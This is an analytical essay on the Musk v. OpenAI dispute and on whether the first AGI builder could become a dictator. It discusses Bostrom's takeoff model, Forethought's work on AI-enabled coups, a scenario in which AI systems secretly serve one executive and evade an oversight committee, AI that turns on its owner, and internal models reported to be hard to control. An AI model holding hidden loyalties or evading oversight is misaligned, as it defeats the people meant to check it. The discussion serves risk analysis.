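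Much of the bargaining took place in conversations that have no public record. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's lawyers, critical ones happened at the 2017 Burning Man festival. The festival ran from late August to early September, which covers the week between Zilis's seven questions and her texts with Brockman about Musk's majority stake. Brockman, a defendant in the case, wrote the published call notes. OpenAI has also blacked out names and whole passages, including the paragraph after Brockman's mention of a "government project".

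We also know much more about Brockman's private thoughts than about anyone else's, because he kept a journal and had to hand it over. It includes unflattering thoughts about money. No comparable journal by Altman or Musk has become public, so we can't tell whether they had similar thoughts.

The most useful documents are the ones that weren't written for Musk, including Brockman's journal, his texts with Sutskever, and the email in which Altman said he was "worried about control". Zilis's notes are less reliable evidence of what the founders believed, because Brockman and Sutskever knew she would report to Musk. Even the journal is imperfect evidence, because people use journals to try out thoughts they later reject, and Brockman often switched between his own opinions and other people's without marking the change.

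### Brockman's journal of 6 November 2017

By early November, the talks over a for-profit had been over for almost seven weeks. According to OpenAI, Zilis had told Brockman and Sutskever in October that Musk wanted them to "commit" to the nonprofit, give him two more board seats, promise not to quit for a time and sign a non-solicit agreement. Musk had also begun to argue for merging OpenAI into Tesla. Brockman's entry for 6 November covers conversations with Altman, Sutskever, Zilis and apparently Musk.

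Musk's lawyers quoted several lines from it. OpenAI's longer extract changes how some of them read:

| Quoted in Musk's filing | What the longer extract adds | Effect of the context |
|---|---|---|
| "we truly want the b-corp" | Earlier in the entry, Sutskever says his preferences are "not set in stone" and that he could be happy in a nonprofit | A real preference, but less firm than it sounds alone |
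| "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" | Brockman goes on to draft something else to say: "right now we have these concerns" | A reason to avoid making a false promise |
| "[Musk's] story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" | Brockman is imagining the "very nasty fight" that would follow a conversion | A prediction, though he concedes that the accusation would be true |
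| "wrong to steal the non-profit" | Brockman writes this after a meeting that he thought had gone very well | A judgment about a possible future act, not a confession |

Judge Gonzalez Rogers relied on some of these lines when she sent the case to trial in January 2026. She wrote that they "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive" Musk about keeping the nonprofit (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026, a blog that follows AI lawsuits). She was deciding whether a jury should hear the evidence, not whether Brockman had lied.

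The longer extract makes her reading of the line about a lie less likely, since someone planning to deceive Musk would have had little reason to rule out the false statement. But the statement Brockman drafted could still have misled Musk by omission. It mentions concerns and a wish to "see the fundraising landscape", but not that he and Sutskever preferred a for-profit or that, as he wrote further down, "the true answer is that we want him out".

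The line's meaning also depends on when Brockman wrote it. Roytburg reports that he wrote it after he and Altman had assured Musk at a meeting that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, which would make it close to an admission. In OpenAI's extract, though, the line appears well before the notes of what seems to be the conversation with Musk, and it reads like preparation for it. The extract has a cut between the two parts, and there may have been an earlier meeting. The complete entry might show when he wrote the line.

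Brockman's line about not being honest is the one that the context explains least. OpenAI answers that the preference for a B-corp "was not a secret", because Brockman and Sutskever had asked Zilis whether a B-corp with Musk was still possible. But Brockman's sentence ends with "just without him". He was worried about hiding a wish for a for-profit that excluded Musk, and OpenAI does not point to any message in which he or Sutskever told Musk about that wish. OpenAI admits that the two privately considered removing Musk from the board.

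They did not remove Musk. OpenAI quotes another line from the entry, in which Brockman records Sutskever "feeling like we morally should not be kicking elon out". OpenAI also says that Brockman and Sutskever never accepted Musk's terms, and so never made the commitment that would have been a lie. This is a reasonable defense against the accusation of a false promise, but the judge's order cites assurances about the nonprofit from both Altman and Brockman in late 2017 and early 2018, so the defense depends on exactly what they said.

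OpenAI added its for-profit arm 16 months after the entry, when Musk had already left. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law whom Roytburg interviewed, doubted that Musk had been defrauded unless someone had explicitly promised him never to create a for-profit subsidiary. The nonprofit still existed, and nonprofits may earn profits. But this legal argument doesn't settle the moral question of whether adding the arm amounted to the theft Brockman had called "pretty morally bankrupt". Brockman's defenders can say that he didn't convert the nonprofit behind Musk's back, since Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement. Critics can respond that the founders still built a for-profit on a charity that Musk had largely funded, and that Brockman had foreseen the objection.

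The 6 November entry has become an important document, but the published extracts contain very little about dictatorship. In them, Brockman worries about raising money, ending up inside Tesla, and Musk starting a competitor. He doesn't mention DeepMind or the danger of one person controlling AGI, though less than two months earlier he and Sutskever had told Musk that their conversation with him might be the most important in the world.

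Brockman's final list of options shows one trace of the earlier fear. He put a "b-corp w/ appropriate control structure" first, then a well-funded nonprofit, then quitting to start something else. He left out joining Tesla, which would have brought money but put Musk in charge. That omission fits a fear of Musk controlling AGI, but it would also fit two people who simply didn't want him as a boss.

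### Money and status

The most damaging passage about money comes from an earlier entry by Brockman, which OpenAI did not discuss in its January post. "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," he wrote. "Is he the 'glorious leader' that I would pick?" Shortly afterward he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion.

The sources disagree about when Brockman wrote this. Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) gives 21 August 2018, but Brockman was writing about whether to accept Musk's terms, and Musk had left the board six months before that date. Roytburg gives September 2017, while Local News Matters dates the question about $1 billion to August 2017. Sherwood News probably has the right day and the wrong year. If so, Brockman was thinking about both Musk's leadership and his own fortune a week before Zilis sent Musk the demand that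 no one person should control AGI.

He also wrote that accepting Musk's terms "nukes two things": "our ability to choose" and "the economics". He added that they might be able to overrule Musk. The first remark is probably the best single piece of evidence about his motives, because he listed control and money side by side and showed no sign of trying to impress anyone. But "our ability to choose" means the founders' own freedom, which is a narrower concern than protecting the world from a dictator.

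In his deposition, Brockman said that the mission was his primary consideration and that money was secondary but "definitely mattered". He eventually agreed that he had been motivated by "potentially getting to $1 billion", according to the exchange quoted in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). His answer is believable because it roughly matches what he wrote in his journal in 2017, though a journal cannot show which consideration mattered more to him.

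At trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Brockman why he had not given the nonprofit the other $29 billion or so of his stake if $1 billion had been enough. Brockman said he had asked Altman how to donate. He also admitted that he had never paid the $100,000 he said he would donate in a 2015 email to Marissa Mayer, then head of Yahoo. Molo asked whether he had lied to her, and Brockman disputed that description. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Molo also compared him to a "guy who robs a bank", and that the judge struck the comparison from the record.

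Brockman also had personal investments in Cerebras and CoreWeave, two companies that made deals with OpenAI. He said he believed he had told Zilis about the investments. The founders had discussed Cerebras in 2017 as a way to get ahead of Google, and it also became a source of private profit for Brockman.

He also cared about status. After the November meeting, he wrote that if the founders could raise the money Musk thought they couldn't, "we'll really have shown him that we can outperform him", a line OpenAI itself published. Several days later, according to Roytburg, he wrote under the heading "our plan" that it "would be nice to be making the billions".

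None of this proves that the fear of dictatorship was insincere, since people can want to be rich and also fear a tyrant. Sutskever and Brockman also acted against their financial interests when they refused Musk in September 2017, because the alternative was a nonprofit with no shares. They could have hoped for a better for-profit later, but they had no assurance of one.

### Sincere fear, bargaining or both?

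If Sutskever and Brockman sincerely feared an "AGI dictatorship", we would expect them to have worried about it in private, raised it before the talks went wrong, and been willing to lose something over it. The documents contain evidence of all three, to some degree. Brockman asked in his journal whether they wanted to be "the people who bring elon to control of the AGI". In August, Zilis recorded their demand for an "ironclad agreement". In September, they risked their shares and Musk's funding.

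A sincere fear should also have been fairly steady, but the founders' fear was not, because by their own account they had nearly accepted Musk's terms. They explained that they had not really imagined succeeding. That is plausible for a laboratory with a few dozen employees, but it means the belief had little influence on what they did for several weeks.

The documents suggest that the warning was not only a way to get more shares or better titles. If it had been, the worry should appear mainly in messages to Musk, with a counter-offer attached, and the private notes should discuss using it to pressure him. The published documents contain no such discussion. In the September email, Sutskever and Brockman asked for no extra shares, offered to give up their equity and criticized Altman, their ally against Musk on control. The email was a poor way to bargain for shares or titles, and it ended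 the talks.

Still, the warning came amid plenty of bargaining. The Associated Press described the dispute as "a 2017 internal power struggle" in a report that ABC News carried as *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Musk and Altman both wanted to be chief executive, and Sutskever and Brockman had spent weeks negotiating over percentages. Most of the journal remains private, and the unpublished notes might contain the tactical discussion missing from the published ones.

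The documents mostly fit a mixture of motives, with principle and self-interest appearing together and the balance shifting as the offers changed. In August, Brockman thought Musk's terms threatened both control and money. By mid-September the financial terms had improved, and he and Sutskever were ready to accept until they decided they had neglected the question of control. By November, fundraising and Tesla were taking up most of their attention. Their fear of a dictatorship was probably real, but they often gave other concerns more weight.

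The evidence about Altman is harder to interpret. The other two say he resisted Musk's demands earlier and more firmly than they did. But he was competing with Musk for the top job, so he had less to lose by opposing one-person control when the person was Musk. His 2017 emails would have been much the same whether he was sincere or purely ambitious.

Musk warned about Google controlling AGI before OpenAI existed, and he donated $38 million to the nonprofit, an odd way to begin if he had wanted only power or profit. Yet despite his fear of concentrated control, he asked for initial control of OpenAI himself. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that in March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers said there was evidence that Musk had considered turning it into a for-profit himself. Brockman also questioned how strongly Musk believed in AGI. After talking to Zilis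 in November 2017, he noted that Musk would not risk his personal money or give up on Mars. Brockman wrote "then why not?" if Musk really thought AGI would come first and "change everything".

That test is fair but demanding. Most people who believe something is very important still don't spend their whole fortune on it, but Brockman had not paid his own $100,000.

### What they did with power later

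The founders' conduct after 2018 is useful evidence because by then each had had a chance to run an AI company or choose who would. It can show whether they kept to their principle when it limited them, but it cannot prove what they believed in 2017, since people change.

In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company, controlled by its nonprofit board, that let investors earn a return up to a limit. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft and others were unwilling to donate billions of dollars without getting something back. This structure fits the founders' stated fear fairly well, because the board could dismiss the chief executive and Altman sat on it as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

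The profit cap was loose. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes, Microsoft could earn up to 20 times its first $1 billion, and its chief financial officer wrote in an internal email that the limit was not "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". But later agreements that gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. This is consistent with not wanting a single large company to own AGI, though it left AGI with OpenAI.

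The structure was seriously tested in November 2023, when the board removed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Harrison Dupré 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). He returned five days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left the board. The nonprofit had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, but it could not make the decision last.

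Two of those directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified about how Altman had dealt with their oversight. McCauley agreed that the board removed him partly for false statements about which changes to GPT-4 had passed a safety review, and for not telling the board about ChatGPT before its release. Toner said the directors learned only later that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. She also thought Altman and Brockman had been "searching for an excuse" to push out another director, Adam D'Angelo, because he had started to oversee the company more actively. Altman had cited a conflict of interest, since D'Angelo's company sold a product that used competitors' models, but Toner said this did not meet the standard the board had agreed on.

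Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, supported part of this account. According to Harrison Dupré, she testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. Fortune (2025) reported that a former employee went further in a court filing that year, writing that OpenAI had used its charter and mission as "a facade to manipulate its workforce and the public".

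Altman rejected the accusations. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury, according to Fortune. Toner and McCauley had tried to remove him, and Murati now runs a competing company, so none of them is a neutral witness. Altman also returned with the support of the staff and of Sutskever, who changed sides because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". Still, someone who thought no one person should control AGI ought to have welcomed active directors, and the testimony suggests that Altman often treated them as an obstacle.

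Sutskever's part in removing Altman fits his 2017 email better. He had doubted Altman's motives then, and in 2023 he acted on similar doubts while holding about $4 billion of vested OpenAI shares, according to an estimate in a text exchange that Heath describes. He may have reversed himself to protect his money, or because he realized he was about to wreck the laboratory he had spent eight years building.

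Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a safe superintelligent AI. He became its chief executive in 2025. Starting the company supports the view that he takes both the power and the danger of such systems seriously. He also now leads a private laboratory trying to build one. The company has told the public little about who could overrule him, the kind of information he asked Musk for in 2017.

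Musk has repeatedly sought or held the kind of control that Sutskever and Brockman warned him about. In February 2023, Altman complained to him in a message about his public attacks on OpenAI, and Musk replied that "the fate of civilization is at stake". Musk founded xAI the next month, and it is now part of SpaceX, which he runs. In early 2025, he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for a controlling stake in OpenAI's nonprofit, an offer that Gonzalez Rogers said undermined his claim that OpenAI's plans would cause him irreparable harm, according to Fortune (2025).

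Musk's defenders can reasonably reply that another strong laboratory makes it harder for Google or OpenAI to have AGI alone, so xAI could be the "counterweight" he had wanted since 2018. He also asked the court to send any damages to OpenAI's nonprofit instead of to him. But OpenAI's lawyers won the right to question him about xAI's safety record. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) counted this among his setbacks because it cast doubt on his reputation as a protector of the original mission. On its page about the dispute, OpenAI attributes his behavior to "jealousy" and regret at having left. That is an opponent's guess about his feelings, and his emails about Google began before he had anything at OpenAI to be jealous of.

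All four went on to lead or help lead AI companies, and none gave up the goal of building very powerful AI. Each has worried more about somebody else having control than about having it himself. They could still be sincere, since people who trust their own intentions can believe that the world is safer with them in charge. Sutskever and Brockman had refused to rely on that belief in Musk's case.

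### What Altman and Brockman say now

Altman's February 2023 message to Musk is better evidence of his views than most of what he has said since, because he wrote it privately and a year before the lawsuit. He told Musk he thought OpenAI had kept Google, and everyone else, from heading toward "unilateral control over AGI", and that he believed they both saw this as critical. He was trying to calm Musk down, and called him "my hero" in the same message, so he had a reason to stress what they agreed on. But the message shows that he did not invent this concern for the trial.

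In April 2026, the month jury selection began, Altman published a blog post comparing the desire to be the one who controls AGI to Tolkien's "ring of power". He wrote that this desire made people behave badly, and that the answer was to share the technology so that nobody had the ring. Musk had used the same image against DeepMind in 2015. Altman's version can apply to anyone in the field, including himself. It also suited his defense, which was that he had stopped Musk from taking control.

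On 30 November 2026, he and Brockman made the more specific proposal that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a laboratory should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

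The proposal to limit AI's abilities is closer to Brockman's "better red than dead" email of January 2018 than to the email he and Sutskever sent Musk in 2017. Such a limit could keep humans in control of AI and still leave one person in control of everyone else. It would reduce that danger only indirectly, by making it harder for one laboratory to get far ahead of the others.

Altman's blog post is about who should hold power, but it does not bind him to anything. The November proposal would require OpenAI to give something up if its limits were strict and enforced, which would make it better evidence of sincerity than another statement of principle. Until OpenAI gives up an advantage because of such a limit, though, the proposal mainly shows what Altman and Brockman want others to think they believe, at a time when many people are frightened of their company.

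## Could the first to build AGI become a dictator?

When Sutskever and Brockman warned Musk about an AGI dictatorship, they assumed that whoever controlled the first AGI could rule everyone else. Nick Bostrom had argued something similar three years earlier in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Altman recommended on his blog.

### How a small lead could become decisive

Bostrom's argument has five steps:

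1. Once an AI is good enough at AI research, it contributes more to its own improvement than people do. Bostrom calls this point the "crossover". Progress may then become very fast.
2. Rival technology projects usually finish a few months to a few years apart. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States, but the two countries first sent people into space only a month apart.
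3. A hard takeoff would be shorter than most of those gaps, so the leader would probably complete it before anyone else had begun.
4. The leader could then use its far more capable AI to stop competitors from catching up.
5. With no competitors left, a single decision-maker would have the final say over the whole world. Bostrom calls this a "singleton".

A short example shows why speed matters so much. Suppose two laboratories make the same progress six months apart. If AI's ability doubles every year, the leader's system is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every month, the leader's system is 64 times as capable, although the follower is still only six months behind. (Nobody has an agreed unit for "capable", so the multiples are only illustrative.)

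In both cases the ratio between the two laboratories stays the same over time. Bostrom also gave a model in which the ratio grows. There, the rate of improvement equals the effort put in by people and machines divided by the difficulty of improving the AI. Before the crossover, people supply a constant effort *c*, and ability *I* doubles every 18 months. Afterward the AI adds its own effort, and the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and ability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. By then, a competitor that reached the crossover six months after the leader would have grown only about fourfold since its own crossover. The leader would be about 260 times as capable as the competitor, up from about 1.26 times when the leader reached the crossover.

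Bostrom offered this model as an illustration, not a forecast. It depends on his assumption that improving an AI gets easier as the AI gets better. If the difficulty stays constant and the AI does all the work, growth is exponential and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's doesn't increase. If improvements get harder to find, the follower may catch up.

The takeoff could last longer than a few days. Bostrom described one that takes a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence. A laboratory with a six-month head start would reach superintelligence three months before its nearest competitor reached the crossover.

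The fourth and fifth steps depend on what the leader chooses to do. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to take over the world. Conquest would have killed an enormous number of people. Bostrom thought a leader would be more tempted if they could disarm everyone else without hurting anybody. That is plausible, but it would take a far larger advantage than being the first to build an AI that can do most human work.

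### From one project to one person

Even if Bostrom is right, a single decision-maker need not be a dictator. His earlier paper *What is a Singleton?* (2005) calls such a decision-maker a singleton, and gives a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine as possible forms. Nobody could threaten the supremacy of any of them. So a decisive lead could put one laboratory or country in charge of the world without settling who controlled that laboratory or country.

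Groups have a built-in protection against takeover from within. In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagined 60 members of a group of 100 seizing power from the other 40. Then 35 of the 60 might turn on the remaining 25, and so on. Since anybody could be the next victim, most members have a reason to defend the rules. A dictator also needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who wrote it for the research organization Forethought, are concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas that matter for seizing power, including robots that could replace soldiers. They describe three dangers:

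- Leaders could replace people with AI workers that are openly loyal to them and never refuse an order.
- AI systems could appear to serve an institution while secretly serving one person.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves.

The first danger is that a leader with AGI would no longer need people who could refuse to help. An army officer who orders an illegal attack risks the troops disobeying, and a company chief with a criminal plan risks an engineer reporting it. Neither would face that risk if machines that obeyed whoever was in charge replaced the troops and the engineer. Strikes and resignations would also lose their force. Sutskever and Brockman made a narrower version of this point in 2017, when they told Musk that their ability to leave would stop restraining him once the company was close to AGI.

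But machines that can replace soldiers and staff don't have to obey one person. Their makers could train them to follow the law and to refuse orders that would help someone seize power. Forethought recommends this, along with independent checks for hidden loyalties, shared access to the best systems, and military purchases from several suppliers. It worries that leaders would resist these limits, especially during a war, and that it is hard to say in advance what an AI should do when two authorities disagree about what is legal.

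This argument requires weaker assumptions than Bostrom's. Forethought considers the danger much greater if a single project is ahead, but still serious if several companies have similar AI, because someone could use it against their own country's institutions without first defeating every other laboratory. A dictator of one country would not rule the world, though Forethought thinks that country might go on to dominate the others if it led in AI. So even if the founders were wrong about a decisive worldwide lead, they would still have had a good reason not to let one person control a powerful AI.

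The 2017 argument over board seats may have covered only part of the problem. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, an essay Alex Kastner published in October 2025, describes a fictional chief executive who secretly makes his company's AI loyal to himself, without ever winning a board vote for absolute power. The government then sets up an oversight committee and takes away his special access, but the committee relies on AI that already serves him. He eventually rules from behind an elected president. A balanced board like the one Sutskever and Brockman wanted could stop him only if someone were also able to check what the AI was doing.

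The essay quotes their "AGI dictatorship" email as evidence that OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of such an outcome. Members of AI Futures Project put the probability of a company chief using AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 percent, assuming that AI itself does not take over. These are guesses by people who spend their time thinking about such dangers, and the highest is ten times the lowest. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance of an AI takeover would have to halve the figures to get the overall probability.

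The story also requires several things to be true at once. The company must know how to set an AI's goals, while nobody can reliably check what those goals are. The essay acknowledges that these two assumptions are in tension. The company also needs a commanding lead, and its leader must want power badly enough to commit a terrible crime. A story this detailed tends to seem more likely than it is, though other routes to a dictatorship might require fewer coincidences.

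### Could anyone stop the leader?

One objection is that rivals might stay close to the leader. Daniel Kokotajlo summarized it in 2019 in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. According to the objection, sudden jumps in technology are rare and one project is unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world. Progress should therefore look more like the Industrial Revolution, with many groups trading and stealing ideas, and weaker groups joining forces against the leader. Kokotajlo disagreed, arguing that gradual progress could still give one project a decisive advantage. The example with monthly doubling partly supports him, because the leader gains an enormous advantage without a sudden jump. But the example assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, which has seldom been true of AI companies.

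The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought the leader would also be too small. He was commenting on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Readers were discussing a claim that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader objected that the team would only have to outproduce the parts of the world that could stop it, such as its armies. Christiano answered that even a 10,000-fold increase would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces.

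The leading companies have grown since then. A company with a budget of $100 billion would need to become only 100 times as productive to match the output of the team in the example. That is still a huge increase, but Christiano's objection is much weaker than it was in 2014.

He also thought that if one firm came to dominate the economy, somebody would probably seize its assets by force. Governments have police and armies, and Bostrom himself expected them to try to nationalize any project they believed was close to a takeoff. According to the essay on the fictional chief executive, a sufficiently worried government could prevent his coup, and more easily than it could prevent an AI from having the wrong goals. The main danger is that officials might not understand what was happening until too late. A state takeover would also leave the head of state in control of AGI, and Forethought lists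 heads of state among the people who might use AI to seize power.

The outcome would also depend on other countries. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, considers what China might do if it expected the United States to reach superintelligence three months earlier. China might accept defeat or do something drastic, such as attacking American data centers. The threat of an attack could keep whoever was ahead from exploiting their lead, but an attack could also start a war before anyone had superintelligence.

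A secret project would be hard to build on the scale that companies now use. The leading companies' data centers need vast numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, and Forethought expects that some could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2014, by contrast, Bostrom wrote that AI research required only a personal computer and would be difficult to monitor. A government can find a large data center, cut off its power or stop the next shipment of chips, but it can't see from outside how capable the AI has become. When Forethought published its report in April 2025, companies had no duty to reveal what their internal models could do.

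The would-be dictator might also lose control of the AI. From the outside, an AI that loyally helps its owner take power looks the same as one that is using its owner and will turn on him later. AI Futures Project suggests that this might deter some people, since they would have to be unreasonably confident about a system whose goals they could not inspect. This is a serious objection to the idea that the builder would become a dictator, but it should not reassure everyone else much, because the coup might succeed first and the AI take over afterward. The risk also deters only people who believe in it, and those most eager for power may be the most willing to trust their own AI.

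### How good were the founders' forecasts?

Musk's 0 percent estimate of December 2018 applied only if OpenAI did not change dramatically. OpenAI then added a for-profit arm and raised billions from Microsoft, so its later success doesn't strictly prove him wrong, and he was right that it needed far more money.

His other predictions were less accurate. Google did not make everyone else irrelevant, and OpenAI did not need Tesla, which Musk had called "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google". OpenAI's GPT-4 model topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to the research group Epoch AI. The index combines many tests of AI models into one score.

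The table includes several other, smaller forecasts that anyone can check, taken from Sutskever's summer 2017 email updates in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

| Sutskever's forecast | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's program beats all humans at one-on-one Dota 2 | August 2017 | It beat top players that month |
| OpenAI completely solves "adversarial examples", inputs altered to fool an AI | August 2017 | Missed |
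| A physical robot hand solves a Rubik's cube | September 2017 | Missed; still on Altman's list of plans in December 2018 |
| Convincing chatbots | July 2020 | About two years late, if ChatGPT counts as the first |
| AIs consistently win programming competitions | July 2020 | Missed, but AI beat the best human team at a top contest in 2025 |
| An AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Missed, but AI had done so by November 2026 |
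| Robotics is "completely solved" | July 2020 | Missed |
| A real chance of AGI, once researchers find the algorithm | 2023 to 2025 | No AGI by the end of 2025 |

The programming result comes from the 2025 final of the leading university contest, where OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11 (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*). The theorem is VP ≠ VNP, which is related to the question of whether P equals NP and had been an open problem since the late 1970s. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of it in November 2026, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in a post titled *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

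Sutskever usually predicted advances too early, but he was right about which ones were coming in software. His worst forecast was that somebody would solve the whole field of robotics by 2020. Forethought wrote in 2025 that robots still needed significant technical progress before they could match people at every task. This matters for the fear of dictatorship because a ruler without capable robots still needs human soldiers.

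He also expected researchers to find the algorithm for AGI by having AIs compete in a simulation, but the systems that made OpenAI famous learned mainly by predicting text. So he was better at predicting how far computing power would take AI than which method would benefit from it.

Sutskever's claim that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware is harder to judge. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest single training run would cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027. If a company's chips last four years and one run occupies all of them for three months, a run that uses up $1 billion worth of hardware needs about $16 billion of chips. This rough calculation suggests that his figure was too low, but not absurdly so, though some of the $1 billion would go on electricity and staff. Companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, which can cost far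 more than training one model.

How close today's systems are to AGI is also debatable. In a report for Epoch, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. That standard may be high, and the same generation of AI is proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But AGI has to be good at most intellectual work, not just mathematics.

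### How close are the leading companies?

Nobody has a large public lead. No model since GPT-4 has stayed at the top of Epoch's index for close to a year. Another OpenAI model, o1, had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months.

By autumn 2026, three companies were very close together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Epoch had calculated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so a two-point lead was less than two months of progress. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied Fable 5.1 in October, the closest Google had been to the top since February.

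On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which beat the previous record by five points, or about four months of progress at the usual rate. Just over a week later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

Other tests put different models first. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its own index, behind Fable 5.2. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra first on a set of 206 professional tasks but found it bad at software engineering. Since the winner depends on the test, the overall gap between the top models is probably small. But a combined score can hide differences that matter. In Epoch's trial of its own office work, Astra averaged 65 percent of the required standard, 17 points below Fable 5.2, even though the two were nearly level on the index. If one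 company's AI were much better at AI research, other companies might not notice from the rankings how far ahead it was getting.

Models that anyone can download are further behind. Mantell and Stewart put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. In Bostrom's terms, that is a normal delay for a technology race, and it means the public gets close to the leading ability in that field within a year.

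These results count against the founders' expectation that one laboratory would leave the others behind. Sutskever was right that rising costs would shrink the field. According to Forethought, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge, by April 2025. But three companies are enough to prevent a monopoly. Anthropic also fits poorly with the founders' expectation, because former OpenAI employees started it and brought their experience with them.

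That kind of leak might not continue. AI workers don't resign to start competitors, and Bostrom noted in 2014 that a rival could not hire them away or bribe them. If AI replaces most of a lab's researchers, followers will lose one of their main ways of catching up.

All of these comparisons also leave out unreleased models. When Forethought published its report, companies were already using new models internally for months before releasing them. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap between their public models. The gap between these companies and everyone else, including governments that rely on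 public tests, is certainly larger than it looks. If the companies struggle to control these models, the possibility that nobody will be able to control an AI deserves at least as much attention as the possibility of one man using it to become a dictator.

OpenAI's one-year lead with GPT-4 did not give it power over its rivals, let alone over governments. But GPT-4 could not do much AI research by itself, so OpenAI could not use it to widen that lead in the way Bostrom described. The leading companies are now using AI for a growing share of their research. If that made progress ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the 2026 rate.
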